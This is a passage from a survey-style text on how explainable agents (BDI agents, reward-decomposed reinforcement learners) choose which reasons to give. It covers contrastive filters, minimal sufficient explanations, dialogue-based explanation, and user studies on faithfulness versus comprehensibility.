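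The filter is much less effective if the foil is going to the shop. The fork is then at the top of the tree, so all six reasons lie at or below it, and under the published rules the agent must give them all. Two of them don't help explain why it avoided the shop. Ann's absence only rules out her office, and the choice between cards matters only once the agent has decided on the kitchen. The filter removes the reasons that the two courses of action share, but it can leave in others that don't explain why the agent chose one over the other.

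Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil in 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and at most five levels. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly flat, so the difference kept growing. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for an elevator controller and a logistics task from a competition for agent programs. These tests only counted factors and did not assess whether the remaining ones were those a listener would want. Nobody could judge that for the random trees, because their conditions have no meaning.

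People often leave the foil unstated. In that case, the method treats every alternative first step that would have replaced the action as a foil, and removes a reason only if it would remove that reason for every foil. In the coffee example, going to the shop is one of the foils, so all six reasons again remain.

An agent that guesses a single foil can give a shorter answer, but it may leave out the reason the listener wanted. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot making pancakes flips one with a spatula when the first side is ready. Its contrastive answer, with tossing the pancake as the foil, was "I did this because I have a spatula". The answer left out that the first side was ready, because that was an equally good reason to toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment needed that reason. Participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full answer here,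 and he suggests that they had a different foil in mind.

They also preferred the full answer in a scenario that seems to have the same problem. A rescue drone had agreed to guide somebody, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive answer was that it flew towards the station instead of charging because it was not at the station. The person waiting would want to know why the drone didn't come, but this answer omits the low battery.

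The foil may be easier to guess when the question is about a goal. In Jasinski and colleagues' contrastive explanations of a goal's status, a goal can have only a few statuses, so there are few possible foils. For example, somebody who asks why the rescue robot's goal of going to zone (2,6) was merely pursuable probably wants to know why it was not chosen.

### Finding out when the alternative became impossible

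In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari select events from the agent's log instead of reasons from a tree. Their method needs the log, the agent's library of plans, and a question with a stated foil. Each plan has a trigger and a list of conditions under which the agent can use it.

1. Find the plan that produced the action.
2. Find the plans that contain the foil. If there are several, take the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.
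3. List the conditions that the foil's plan has and the actual plan does not.
4. For each of these, search the log backwards from the agent's choice for the last event that made the condition false.

In the paper's main example, a household robot orders beer online instead of getting one from the fridge. The plan for getting one requires that there be beer in the fridge and that the robot not already be holding one. The plan for ordering has neither condition. The robot's hands were empty, so no event had made the second condition false, and the last step removes it from the explanation. For the first condition, the log records when the robot found the fridge empty. Under Winikoff's method, the robot would give the empty fridge as its reason. Under the paper's method, it also gives the time it found the fridge empty, which would be useful to an owner who remembers putting beer in there at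 noon.

The last event before a choice can be a poor explanation of it. In another of Davies and Esfandiari's examples, a car that usually turns right at a junction turns left after a report of heavy traffic. The foil's plan requires the car's chosen route to be to the right, and the last relevant event is the car dropping that route. The resulting explanation, that the car turned left because it no longer planned to turn right, is true but unhelpful. The traffic report came one step earlier, and the method can add such earlier steps only if the log contains enough information to link them.

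The method also cannot explain why the agent chose one plan if the agent could have used either. No condition failed in that case, so the log would have to include how the agent ranked the two. Winikoff's method gives a reason in such cases, but only by assuming a preference.

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX Explain Actually*, likewise build explanations from what an agent actually did, including plans it repeated and plans that failed. They also define messages that let one agent ask another to explain a past action.

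### Giving enough reasons to outweigh the others

From a valuing, the listener learns which option the agent preferred, but not by how much or in what respect. Agents that learn from rewards by trial and error can often supply both. Such an agent typically estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues showed how to use these estimates to select reasons. They split the reward into meaningful types, such as a penalty for using fuel and a bonus for landing safely, and had the agent learn a separate estimate for each type.

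Let $\Delta_c$ be the amount by which the chosen action beats the alternative on reward type $c$. A positive $\Delta_c$ is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it. The total of the reasons against is

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

A minimal sufficient explanation consists of two sets. $MSX^+$ is the smallest set of advantages that together exceed $d$. $MSX^-$ is the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why all of those advantages were necessary. To find it, one removes the smallest advantage from $MSX^+$, which leaves

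$$v = \sum_{c \in MSX^+} \Delta_c \; - \min_{c \in MSX^+} \Delta_c$$

and takes the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds $v$. If several sets of the same size qualify, the one with the larger total wins.

Suppose a delivery robot takes a canal path instead of the main road, for these reasons:

| Canal path compared with the road | Difference in expected reward |
|---|---|
| Shorter trip | +6 |
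| Less battery used | +5 |
| Fewer kerbs | +1 |
| Risk of falling in the water | −4 |
| Weaker radio signal | −3 |
| Dirtier wheels | −0.5 |

The disadvantages add up to 7.5. The shorter trip alone does not outweigh them, but with the battery saving it comes to 11, so these two advantages are $MSX^+$. Without the battery saving, only 6 of the 11 would remain. The risk of falling in the water does not exceed 6 by itself, but with the weaker signal it comes to 7, so these two disadvantages are $MSX^-$. The robot would explain that the path is shorter and saves battery, and that it needed both advantages to make up for the water and the weak signal. It would leave out the kerbs and the dirty wheels.

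Such an explanation can make a close decision look easy. Suppose a choice has one advantage, worth 8, and two disadvantages, worth 4 and 3.5. The advantage outweighs both together, so it is $MSX^+$ by itself. Without it, the advantages total zero, which either disadvantage alone exceeds, so $MSX^-$ contains only the larger one. The listener hears that an advantage of 8 outweighed a disadvantage of 4, when the disadvantages actually totaled 7.5. Giving the totals for and against would correct this and would add only two numbers.

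Juozapaitis and colleagues contrast their rule with an earlier, stricter one by Omar Khan and colleagues, which assumes that any reason left out has the worst possible value. The selected reasons are then enough to determine the decision whatever the values of the others, but the explanations are longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer to use the agent's estimates of the disadvantages, since its preferences are based on those.

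They applied their rule to an agent landing a simulated spacecraft on the moon. When they asked why the agent fired its main engine near the landing pad instead of doing nothing, the explanation consisted mainly of the craft's speed and its distance from the pad, although one would expect avoiding a crash to matter most at that point. The rewards for speed and distance were extras meant to help the agent learn, but they had come to dominate its decisions.

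A minimal sufficient explanation is only as accurate as the separate estimates it uses. In a simple game with gold and treasure, one learning method made an agent walk into a wall right next to the treasure until time ran out. The method had learned each estimate as if the agent would later pursue only that type of reward. The estimate for gold was therefore based on the agent collecting the gold, although it never did. An explanation built from these estimates would be faithful, because the agent did base its choice on them, but it would mention gold that the agent was never going to collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method avoids this by basing every estimate on what the agent as a whole would do next.

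The rule also assumes that an action's value is the sum of its parts. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) extends the rule to agents that combine their reasons in more complicated ways. The paper's agent predicts several properties of what will happen after each action, and a learned formula turns these predictions into a value. The agent chooses by this value, so the predictions are among its actual reasons.

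Lin and colleagues divide the difference in value among the properties by moving gradually from the rejected option's properties to the chosen option's and adding up how much each property changes the value along the way. Suppose a robot courier values a trip by multiplying the number of parcels by the pay per parcel. A trip with three parcels at £2 each is worth £6, and a trip with one parcel at £1 is worth £1. Between the two trips, the average pay per parcel is £1.50, so the two extra parcels account for £3. The average number of parcels is two, so the extra £1 per parcel accounts for £2. Together these make up the £5 difference. One can then select the largest advantages as before. Lin and colleagues give only these advantages, without the disadvantages that show why each is necessary.

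*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six studies that combine decomposed rewards with other methods of explanation.

### Choosing which decisions to explain

An agent that explains a whole journey must also select which of its decisions to explain. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, do this for a robot crossing a city map divided into squares. For each square, they compare the robot's prospects after its best available move with its prospects after its worst. If the difference is above a threshold, the square is "critical" and the robot explains its move there.

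On one square, the robot could move east or south. The expected distance left to its destination was about 5.7 squares if it moved east and 9.7 if it moved south, a difference of 4. With a threshold of zero, a square is critical if the choice of move affects this distance at all, so this square is critical. The robot's route had seven moves. In its selective explanation, the robot covered four of them and added that all other decisions would lead to equivalent routes. With a higher threshold, it would also omit decisions that made a small difference, and its statement about equivalent routes would no longer be true.

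Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on 100 people. Participants spent less time on an explanation that covered only the critical squares than on one that listed every move, but they rated their understanding lower.

### Giving one type of reason

The simplest rule is to give the same type of reason every time. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tested rules of this kind in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, in which an agent gives the goal directly above the action, the belief that made the action possible, or the next goal or action. These rules need only the action's position in the tree, not a foil or a record of how much each reason counted.

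Applied to the coffee agent, they give very different answers:

| Selection rule | Why did the agent get its own card? |
|---|---|
| Goal directly above | It wanted a staff card. |
| Enabling belief | It had its own card. |
| Next action | It was going to go to the kitchen. |
| Winikoff's filter, with a colleague's card as the foil | It had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's. |

Someone who saw the agent looking for its card might be satisfied with an explanation that gives its goal or next action, but neither would help someone who expected it to borrow a card. Winikoff's method never gives the goal of getting a staff card as a reason, because the agent achieved that goal by choosing one of two options.

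In a study with 30 people, Broekens and colleagues found that giving the goal directly above the action did slightly better on average than the other patterns. However, Winikoff and Sidorenko (*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, 2023) found evidence that explanations with a single reason are too short. Their participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, which none of these patterns provide.

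### Letting the listener ask for more

An agent that doesn't know what the listener wants can start with very little and let her ask. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, define a set of questions and replies for this purpose. The agent keeps a record of what it sensed, what it believed, which plan it selected and what it did at each moment. Each question takes the listener one step back through this record:

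- If she asks why the agent took an action, it names the plan that contained the action.
- If she asks why it selected that plan, it gives the beliefs that the plan required.
- If she asks why it had one of those beliefs, it names either an observation or an earlier plan that added the belief.

Their example program controls a robot such as a Mars rover, which drives to a waypoint and then to a site where it drills for a sample. Suppose a scientist asks why the rover drilled. It names its drilling plan, and when she asks about the plan, it replies that it believed it was at the site and had the goal of taking a sample. She accepts the goal but asks why it believed it was at the site. It replies that its plan for driving there had added the belief. From this she learns that the rover never sensed its arrival, so it would have drilled in the wrong place if its wheels had slipped. She would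 not have learned this with Winikoff's method, which drops any condition that an earlier step in the plan brought about.

A question about a plan remains open until the agent has given every belief the plan required, so the agent doesn't select reasons within a single reply. The listener selects them by accepting some of these beliefs and asking about others.

She can also disagree by saying that a belief was false or that the agent should have used another plan. If she asks why the agent did not do something, it can ask why she expected it to. Some lines of questions end at an observation, because the agent's record goes no further back. Others end when she learns of a plan she didn't know about, or when she and the agent disagree about which plan has priority. She then knows where her own account of events went wrong, without the agent having to estimate her beliefs beforehand, which model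 reconciliation requires.

The listener has more work to do in such a dialogue. Davies and Esfandiari point out that she may have to ask a long chain of questions before she reaches the decisive event. She also has to know what to ask, because the agent names only the plan it used and won't mention an alternative unless she suggests it.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) combines dialogue with contrastive answers. Its robot shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It has a rule to bring back everything the person wants and a stronger rule against stealing, so it buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

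If she asks why the robot didn't bring everything, it replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. This answer leaves out what the robot would have done and which rules it would have broken, and she can ask about either. If she asks why that would have been worse, the robot gives a minimal list of rules it would have broken that together outweigh the rule it did break. This list is much like a minimal sufficient explanation, but the robot gives it only on request.

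If she asks why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. It could have bought the watch instead, and neither choice was better. Under Winikoff's method, an agent infers its preferences from its choices, so it can't report a tie. The robot would report that it preferred the glasses, because the watch was available and the robot didn't buy it.

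### How people select reasons

Many of these rules imitate how people explain things. According to Chen and colleagues and Davies and Esfandiari, Tim Miller argued in a 2019 review of research on human explanation that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that this contrast matters more to them than probabilities or a full list of causes. People also give only a few of the many causes. Contrastive filters and minimal sufficient explanations both produce short answers, but a person explaining a choice of route would rarely add up the disadvantages first. People tend to leave out what they think the listener already knows, which is closer to how model reconciliation selects what to include.

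The three types of reason in Winikoff's method come from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their choices using beliefs, desires and valuings. According to *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, GOAL's page about agents written in the GOAL programming language, Malle also distinguishes reasons from two other things people mention when they explain an action: what made the action possible, and the background that led to the person's reasons. When the robot at the bridge left to look for the patrol, its reason was that people were in danger. A charged battery made the trip possible, and the background includes whoever wrote the robot's standing instructions.

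Agents often explain an action without separating what made it possible from the reasons for choosing it. The coffee agent's contrastive answer includes both its own card, which made its action possible, and its preference for that card, which was a reason for choosing it. Someone who already knows that the agent could have used either card needs to be told only the preference.

The background is harder for an agent to give because much of it predates the agent's records. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, a listener can trace the agent's reasons back to an observation or a plan in its library, but can't ask why the library contains that plan. If the commander asks the robot why it ranks people above convoys, it can say that it was instructed to. She would have to ask the people who wrote the instructions for their reasons.

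## The trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility

An agent that gives only some of its reasons leaves out others that affected its decision. This suggests a trade-off, in which making an explanation easier to understand requires making it less faithful. Experiments support this only in part. Fuller explanations take more effort, but people often prefer them, and in one small experiment the people given the fullest explanations understood the most.

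### Faithful, plausible and comprehensible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced a decision, and comprehensibility is how well the listener can understand and use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

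A separate program trained to explain an agent's decisions by imitating human-written explanations learns to produce convincing text, but nothing connects this text to the agent's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the system's real reasoning.

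Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's ratings measure only plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the system and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users find the words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached them.

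In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues had a language model explain the behavior of simulated search-and-rescue robots. Forty people compared pairs of explanations, giving 1,106 answers about which was more helpful. Half of the explanations from one method contained invented facts or faulty reasoning, but this made no significant difference to people's preferences, either because they didn't notice the errors or because they didn't mind them.

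Storing its reasons helps an agent give faithful explanations but doesn't guarantee them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "interpretable by design" is only a claim until somebody tests it. The rescue robot's goal memory, for example, looks like a direct record of its reasoning but leaves out the energy figures.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can be unfaithful because it includes something false or because it leaves something out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls an explanation sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system. An agent's explanation is less sound if it describes simpler rules than the agent follows, and less complete if it gives only some of the agent's reasons.

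When the robot at the bridge explains that the patrol stopped answering its radio, its explanation is sound but incomplete. The rule "I always go and look for silent patrols" is easy to remember and fits what the robot did, but it would be an unsound explanation because the robot doesn't follow it. Without the relay, the robot would have stayed at the bridge.

Kulesza and colleagues judge completeness by comparing an explanation with the whole system, whereas the earlier standards compare it with the reasons for one decision. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, define completeness as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behavior, which is closer to soundness. Two studies that define completeness differently can therefore reach opposite conclusions about it without contradicting each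 other.

### The argument for a trade-off

The argument that an agent has to choose between faithfulness and comprehensibility rests on three premises:

1. Fuller explanations are longer.
2. Longer explanations are harder to use.
3. Shorter explanations are less faithful.

The trade-off follows from three premises, but each has exceptions. An agent can use these exceptions to add reasons without making its explanation harder to use, or to cut reasons without making it less faithful.

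### Long explanations that add nothing

Adding reasons makes an explanation longer, but so does repetition. In Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a pancake-making robot takes the ingredients from a cupboard. Its full explanation has five parts: it has not collected the ingredients, it has not collected everything it needs, it wants to collect everything it needs, it wants to make pancakes, and all the ingredients are at home. The robot could convey practically the same information in half the words by saying, "I still need the ingredients for the pancakes, and they are all at home."

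In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of repetition in a system that detects events such as illegal fishing and records its reasoning as a logical proof. Their mildest simplification removes only steps that restate a known fact or join several facts into one. When people compared the result with the unsimplified explanation, 65% said the longer version added no helpful information.

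An agent can also shorten an explanation by choosing its content better. In the Rover planning problems, for example, a few well-chosen corrections were enough. Fuller explanations are therefore reliably longer only after the agent has removed repetition and found the shortest explanation that meets its standard.

### Length and effort

Some experiments suggest that longer explanations are harder to use. According to Paterakis and colleagues, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that larger explanations slowed down the 100 people in its study and left them less satisfied. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of explanations made up of concepts, such as the objects in a picture. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts per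 explanation, but participants were most accurate with eight or fewer, so some may have preferred more detail than they could use well.

Length seems to matter less in ordinary conversation. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyzed real conversations between people and AI systems and found no consistent link between the length of a response and the difficulty people had with it. In conversations about finance, when the wording was hard to read, longer responses were associated with less misunderstanding. The extra words may have explained the difficult ones, but an analysis of existing conversations can't establish this.

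### Four explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues directly tested whether people understand more or less when given more information. Their music recommender first searched about 200,000 listeners for people with tastes similar to the user's and picked artists those people liked. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which of those artists' songs the user would enjoy.

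The 17 participants had no background in computer science. Each of them named five artists, listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The explanations differed between four groups:

| Group | How the explanation described the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
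|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes |

Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about the recommender from correct ones. The group with the most sound and complete explanations got three of the top four scores, while most of the group with moderately sound and complete explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best.

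Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. On average, people in the two high-completeness groups named 5.5 features correctly and 4.6 wrongly, while people in the other groups named 4.3 correctly and 6.3 wrongly. The group with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores.

The more accurate account of the trees took more effort. People in the two high-soundness groups expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 times in the other groups. But both high-completeness groups thought the benefits of the explanations were high relative to the effort.

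With only four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best. The scoring also worked against the medium group. Kulesza and colleagues counted it as an error to think that the system followed a single path through a decision tree, but the medium group's explanation showed just that. Participants could therefore lose points for correctly understanding an unsound explanation. A test about the whole system also favors people who were given more information about it. The most useful finding for the trade-off is that the people with the most to read were able to learn from it.

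They also had plenty of time, since sessions lasted up to two hours and a researcher kept asking them questions. By contrast, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which compared highlighting, a bar chart and a longer text, found that participants often spent very little time on the explanations. A commander with a missing patrol might not read a long explanation.

### Why people often want more detail

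In Blom and colleagues' study, people played an analyst who had to decide whether to alert a team to the system's conclusions. They saw two explanations side by side, one simpler than the other, and rated each on statements such as "The explanation of why the prediction was made is satisfying." Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people online, analyzed the answers of 111, and ran a similar study with five defence experts. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the more complex explanation had significantly higher ratings on all five statements.

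People valued some details more than others. They liked rules that connected the facts to the conclusion. One participant found a simplified explanation of a fog forecast disjointed, because it listed weather conditions without explaining why they cause fog. An expert appreciated the technical definition of "illegal fishing activities", which can include activities that don't involve any fish. But people saw little point in a heatwave explanation stating that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25. Blom and colleagues conclude that the type of information matters more than the amount.

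Showing two explanations side by side may have favored the longer one, because people could see what the shorter one left out. Blom and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, in which people preferred more detail even when it was irrelevant to the cause. A high rating for a long explanation may partly reflect a general preference for detail.

Two smaller studies had similar results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked eight people who score sleep recordings how much detail they wanted from an AI assistant. Six chose a medium amount, two chose a detailed explanation, and nobody chose a brief one. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data used to train an AI system. The detailed ones took more mental effort, but people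 preferred them and reported more trust and better understanding.

Longer explanations can therefore take more effort to use without making people understand less. The trade-off argument depends on longer explanations reducing understanding, and the evidence for that is much weaker. When people have little time, though, the extra effort alone may stop them from using an explanation.

### When an explanation lowers confidence

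Winikoff compared full explanations with contrastive ones and with no explanation. He received 161 responses, excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, and analyzed the remaining 104. Each person saw three scenarios with a pancake robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone.

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17, respectively. The drone result is weaker evidence because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042).

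With no explanation, the two systems' medians were 3.33 and 3.5. Both were higher than with full explanations, but the differences were not statistically significant.

At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, had no significant preference in two, and preferred the full explanation in the other two, the pancake flip and the drone's flight to the charging station. But in those last two, people who had received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had received none. People can therefore prefer a full explanation to a shorter one even when it makes them doubt the decision.

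One possible reason is that the full explanations told people little they didn't know. Each scenario began with a description of the situation, so participants already knew that the first side of the pancake was ready and that the drone's battery was low. Under Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition, a fact the listener already knows is not an explanation by itself. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, tested an application for children with type 1 diabetes. Winikoff reports that participants were less likely to follow the application's recommendations when it explained them, and that the researchers also suspected the explanations were repeating familiar information.

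The wording of the full explanations may also have contributed. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, but part of its reason for flying to the charging station was "I have not received any new requests". A participant could easily think it had forgotten the responder. In the two later drone scenarios, the full explanations mention a task to guide the responder, although the drone's job was to deliver supplies. This looks like a mistake in the materials. If so, the full explanations were less sound as well as longer, which could also have reduced trust in the drone.

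Higher trust was a good outcome in this study because Winikoff considered both systems trustworthy. None of the scenarios tested whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a system that was making mistakes. If they did, that would be a reason to avoid them.

### Whether people prefer goals or beliefs

Two explanations of the same length can differ in usefulness, depending on the type of reason they give. In *Do You Get It?* (2010), Broekens and colleagues tested whether different types of action need different types of explanation. People rated how useful and natural each type of explanation was for the actions of a cooking agent. They rated explanations that gave goals slightly higher overall, but the best type depended on the action.

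*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010) studied virtual agents used in training. The researchers asked 20 trainees which of four types of explanation, based on the agents' beliefs and goals, they found most useful. The answers again varied with the scenario. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (2017), Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues had a small humanoid robot explain actions meant to help people manage diabetes. The 19 adults in the study tended more than the 19 children to prefer explanations that gave the robot's goal over ones that gave its beliefs.

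These differences make sense if people want whichever half of the explanation they can't work out themselves. Someone who sees an agent pour batter into a hot pan knows that it wants a pancake, so "I want to make pancakes" adds nothing. But when a robot puts away a child's snack, an observer may not know its goal. The experiments didn't test this directly, but it fits the way people infer a missing belief or goal when they hear only one of the two.

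Winikoff's short and long explanations also differed in the types of reason they gave. All six of his contrastive explanations gave only beliefs, such as "I do not have a mixer", while every full explanation included at least one goal. People who preferred a contrastive explanation may have disliked the obvious goal in the full one, not the greater number of reasons. None of the 12 explanations included a valuing, the type of reason that participants in Winikoff and Sidorenko's earlier study had particularly liked. A better test of length would keep the mix of beliefs, goals and valuings the same and vary only the number of reasons.

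### What the experiments measured

Most of these studies asked people for their opinion of an explanation and did not check what they had learned from it:

| Study | People | What they rated or chose | Test of actual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 17 | Trust in the explanations, costs and benefits | Yes |
| Blom and colleagues | 111, plus 5 experts | Satisfaction, including self-rated understanding | No |
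| *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* | 104 | Trust, preference, self-rated understanding, whether the system acted correctly | No |
| Anik and Bunt | 32 | Trust, fairness, self-rated understanding, effort, preference | Indirectly, through written critiques |
| Broekens and colleagues | 30 | Usefulness and naturalness | No |
| *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* | 20 | Usefulness | No |
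| Kaptein and colleagues | 38 | Preference | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | Helpfulness | No |

The details of Anik and Bunt's design come from *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), Anik's page about the study. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a workshop paper from the same year, Anik and Bunt warn that an explanation can look successful by the usual measures while leading people to overestimate how much they understand.

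The difference matters because a partial explanation could easily do well on self-rated understanding and badly on a test. A listener who hears one clear reason may feel that she understands the decision, and she cannot notice a reason she never heard. Measures of preference and trust have the same weakness. Winikoff mentions a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues (2021) that found no significant difference in understanding between contrastive explanations and ordinary answers to "why?", although people given contrastive explanations were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

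Some recent studies measure people's understanding of explanations separately from their opinions of them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) measured how accurately 316 people understood explanations of an AI system's decisions about credit applications, and asked them how easy the explanations were to understand. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares empty explanations with ones people can act on. Participants practice and take a test before they rate their satisfaction.

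In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), participants answer two questions about each explanation after it disappears. One asks for a fact, and the other requires them to combine at least two pieces of information. They then rate how well they understood the explanation and how much effort it took. The paper notes that such questions also test short-term memory. To test an agent's explanation, one could instead leave it on the screen and ask people what the agent would do in a slightly different situation.

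### When a shorter explanation is less faithful

A shorter explanation is usually less complete, but it can still be fully sound. An omission becomes a problem when the listener uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do next, as with the rescue robot and the man with a closed fracture.

How much harm an omission does depends on which reason is missing. Suppose a hospital robot takes the lift only if its load is heavy, the lift isn't crowded and no fire alarm is ringing. On 100 trips with a heavy load, the lift is crowded 30 times, and a fire alarm rings on one of the other 70 trips. The robot therefore takes the lift 69 times. A listener who treats the robot's explanation as its whole rule would make these mistakes:

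| Reasons the robot gives for taking the lift | Reason left out | Wrong predictions in 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load, lift not crowded, no alarm | None | 0 |
| Heavy load, lift not crowded | No alarm | 1 |
| Heavy load, no alarm | Lift not crowded | 30 |

Both partial explanations leave out one of the three reasons, but one leads to 30 times as many mistakes as the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe fidelity as a measure of how often the decisions someone would make from an explanation match the system's own. The explanation that leaves out the alarm scores 99%, and the other scores 70%. Still, someone planning for a fire would care more about the one mistake caused by leaving out the alarm than about the other explanation's 30.

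One can measure fidelity by giving people an explanation and asking them to predict the system's decisions. Other tests don't need people. For example, one can remove the reasons an explanation mentions and see whether the decision changes, or keep only those reasons and see whether the decision stays the same. A programmer could do this with a BDI agent by deleting beliefs and running the agent again.

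Correct predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model examples of a robot that followed a fixed route, the model learned the pattern well enough to predict the robot's next move correctly 65% of the time, but never identified the reason for the move. A person could likewise predict that a robot will avoid a corridor at noon without knowing whether it is avoiding the crowd or the noise.

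Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the reasoning behind a decision and so loses some information. They therefore recommend judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs but not others.

Listeners may not notice when they reach a case where an explanation fails. Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, note that any causal explanation can be extended, yet people judge some to be more complete than others. They propose that people consider an explanation complete when they can form a single mental model of it. If so, a story with one cause and one effect may feel complete even if the agent had five other reasons. *Explanation Navigator* deals with the related problem of people drawing conclusions that go beyond what an explanation covers.

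An agent can also shorten an explanation by replacing its real reasons with a simpler, false one, as in Kulesza and colleagues' low-soundness group. People in that group heard that a single feature had determined each choice. One participant couldn't understand why the system kept using loudness and ignored everything else. Members of the group gave the three lowest trust ratings in the study, although their explanations were highly complete.

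Kulesza and colleagues' participants seem to have noticed a falsehood that Zhang and colleagues' participants missed or ignored, perhaps because they saw the same implausible reason for song after song, while Zhang and colleagues' participants judged each explanation separately. But they couldn't tell soundness from completeness. When asked about the two separately, they gave answers that differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

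If an agent has to shorten an explanation, leaving out a true reason is usually safer than including a false one. The listener can ask for a missing reason later, but a false rule may lead her to wrong conclusions even about cases she thinks she understands. For recommenders whose users find full explanations too much work, Kulesza and colleagues instead suggest reducing soundness and keeping completeness, because users then see more benefit for their effort. That may be reasonable for choosing songs, but a commander deciding whether to trust a robot's judgement needs its actual reasons.

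### Giving the detail in stages

An agent could try to avoid the trade-off by letting the listener ask for more detail, as in Dennis and Oren's dialogue. Kulesza and colleagues suggest this for their recommender, whose users mostly read about particular songs and artists and seldom looked at the overview of the whole process. The visual tool for questioning learned agents in *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) lets people choose which explanations to see, because showing every condition that leads to an action might overwhelm them.

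Anik and Bunt tested whether revealing an explanation in steps reduces effort. Their 32 participants received either a summary or a detailed explanation, and saw it either all at once or in steps. Revealing the information in steps did not effectively reduce mental effort, although people felt that they learned more. A reader who opens every step has just as much to read as one who sees everything at once. An agent that explains itself in steps saves a reader effort only if she can stop early, and stopping early is safe only if she knows what kind of information she is skipping.

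The robot at the bridge could make this easier by mentioning the topics it has left out. For example, it could report the patrol's two missed radio calls, say that it had accounted for the valley's poor reception, and offer to explain why it still thought the patrol was in danger and what the downsides of leaving the survey were. The commander would have only a little more to read and would know that the robot had considered the radios and the convoy.

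## Withholding reasons, misleading and lying

An agent withholds reasons openly when it says which topics it has skipped. If it skips them without saying so, the omission may do the listener no harm, or it may lead her to believe something false.

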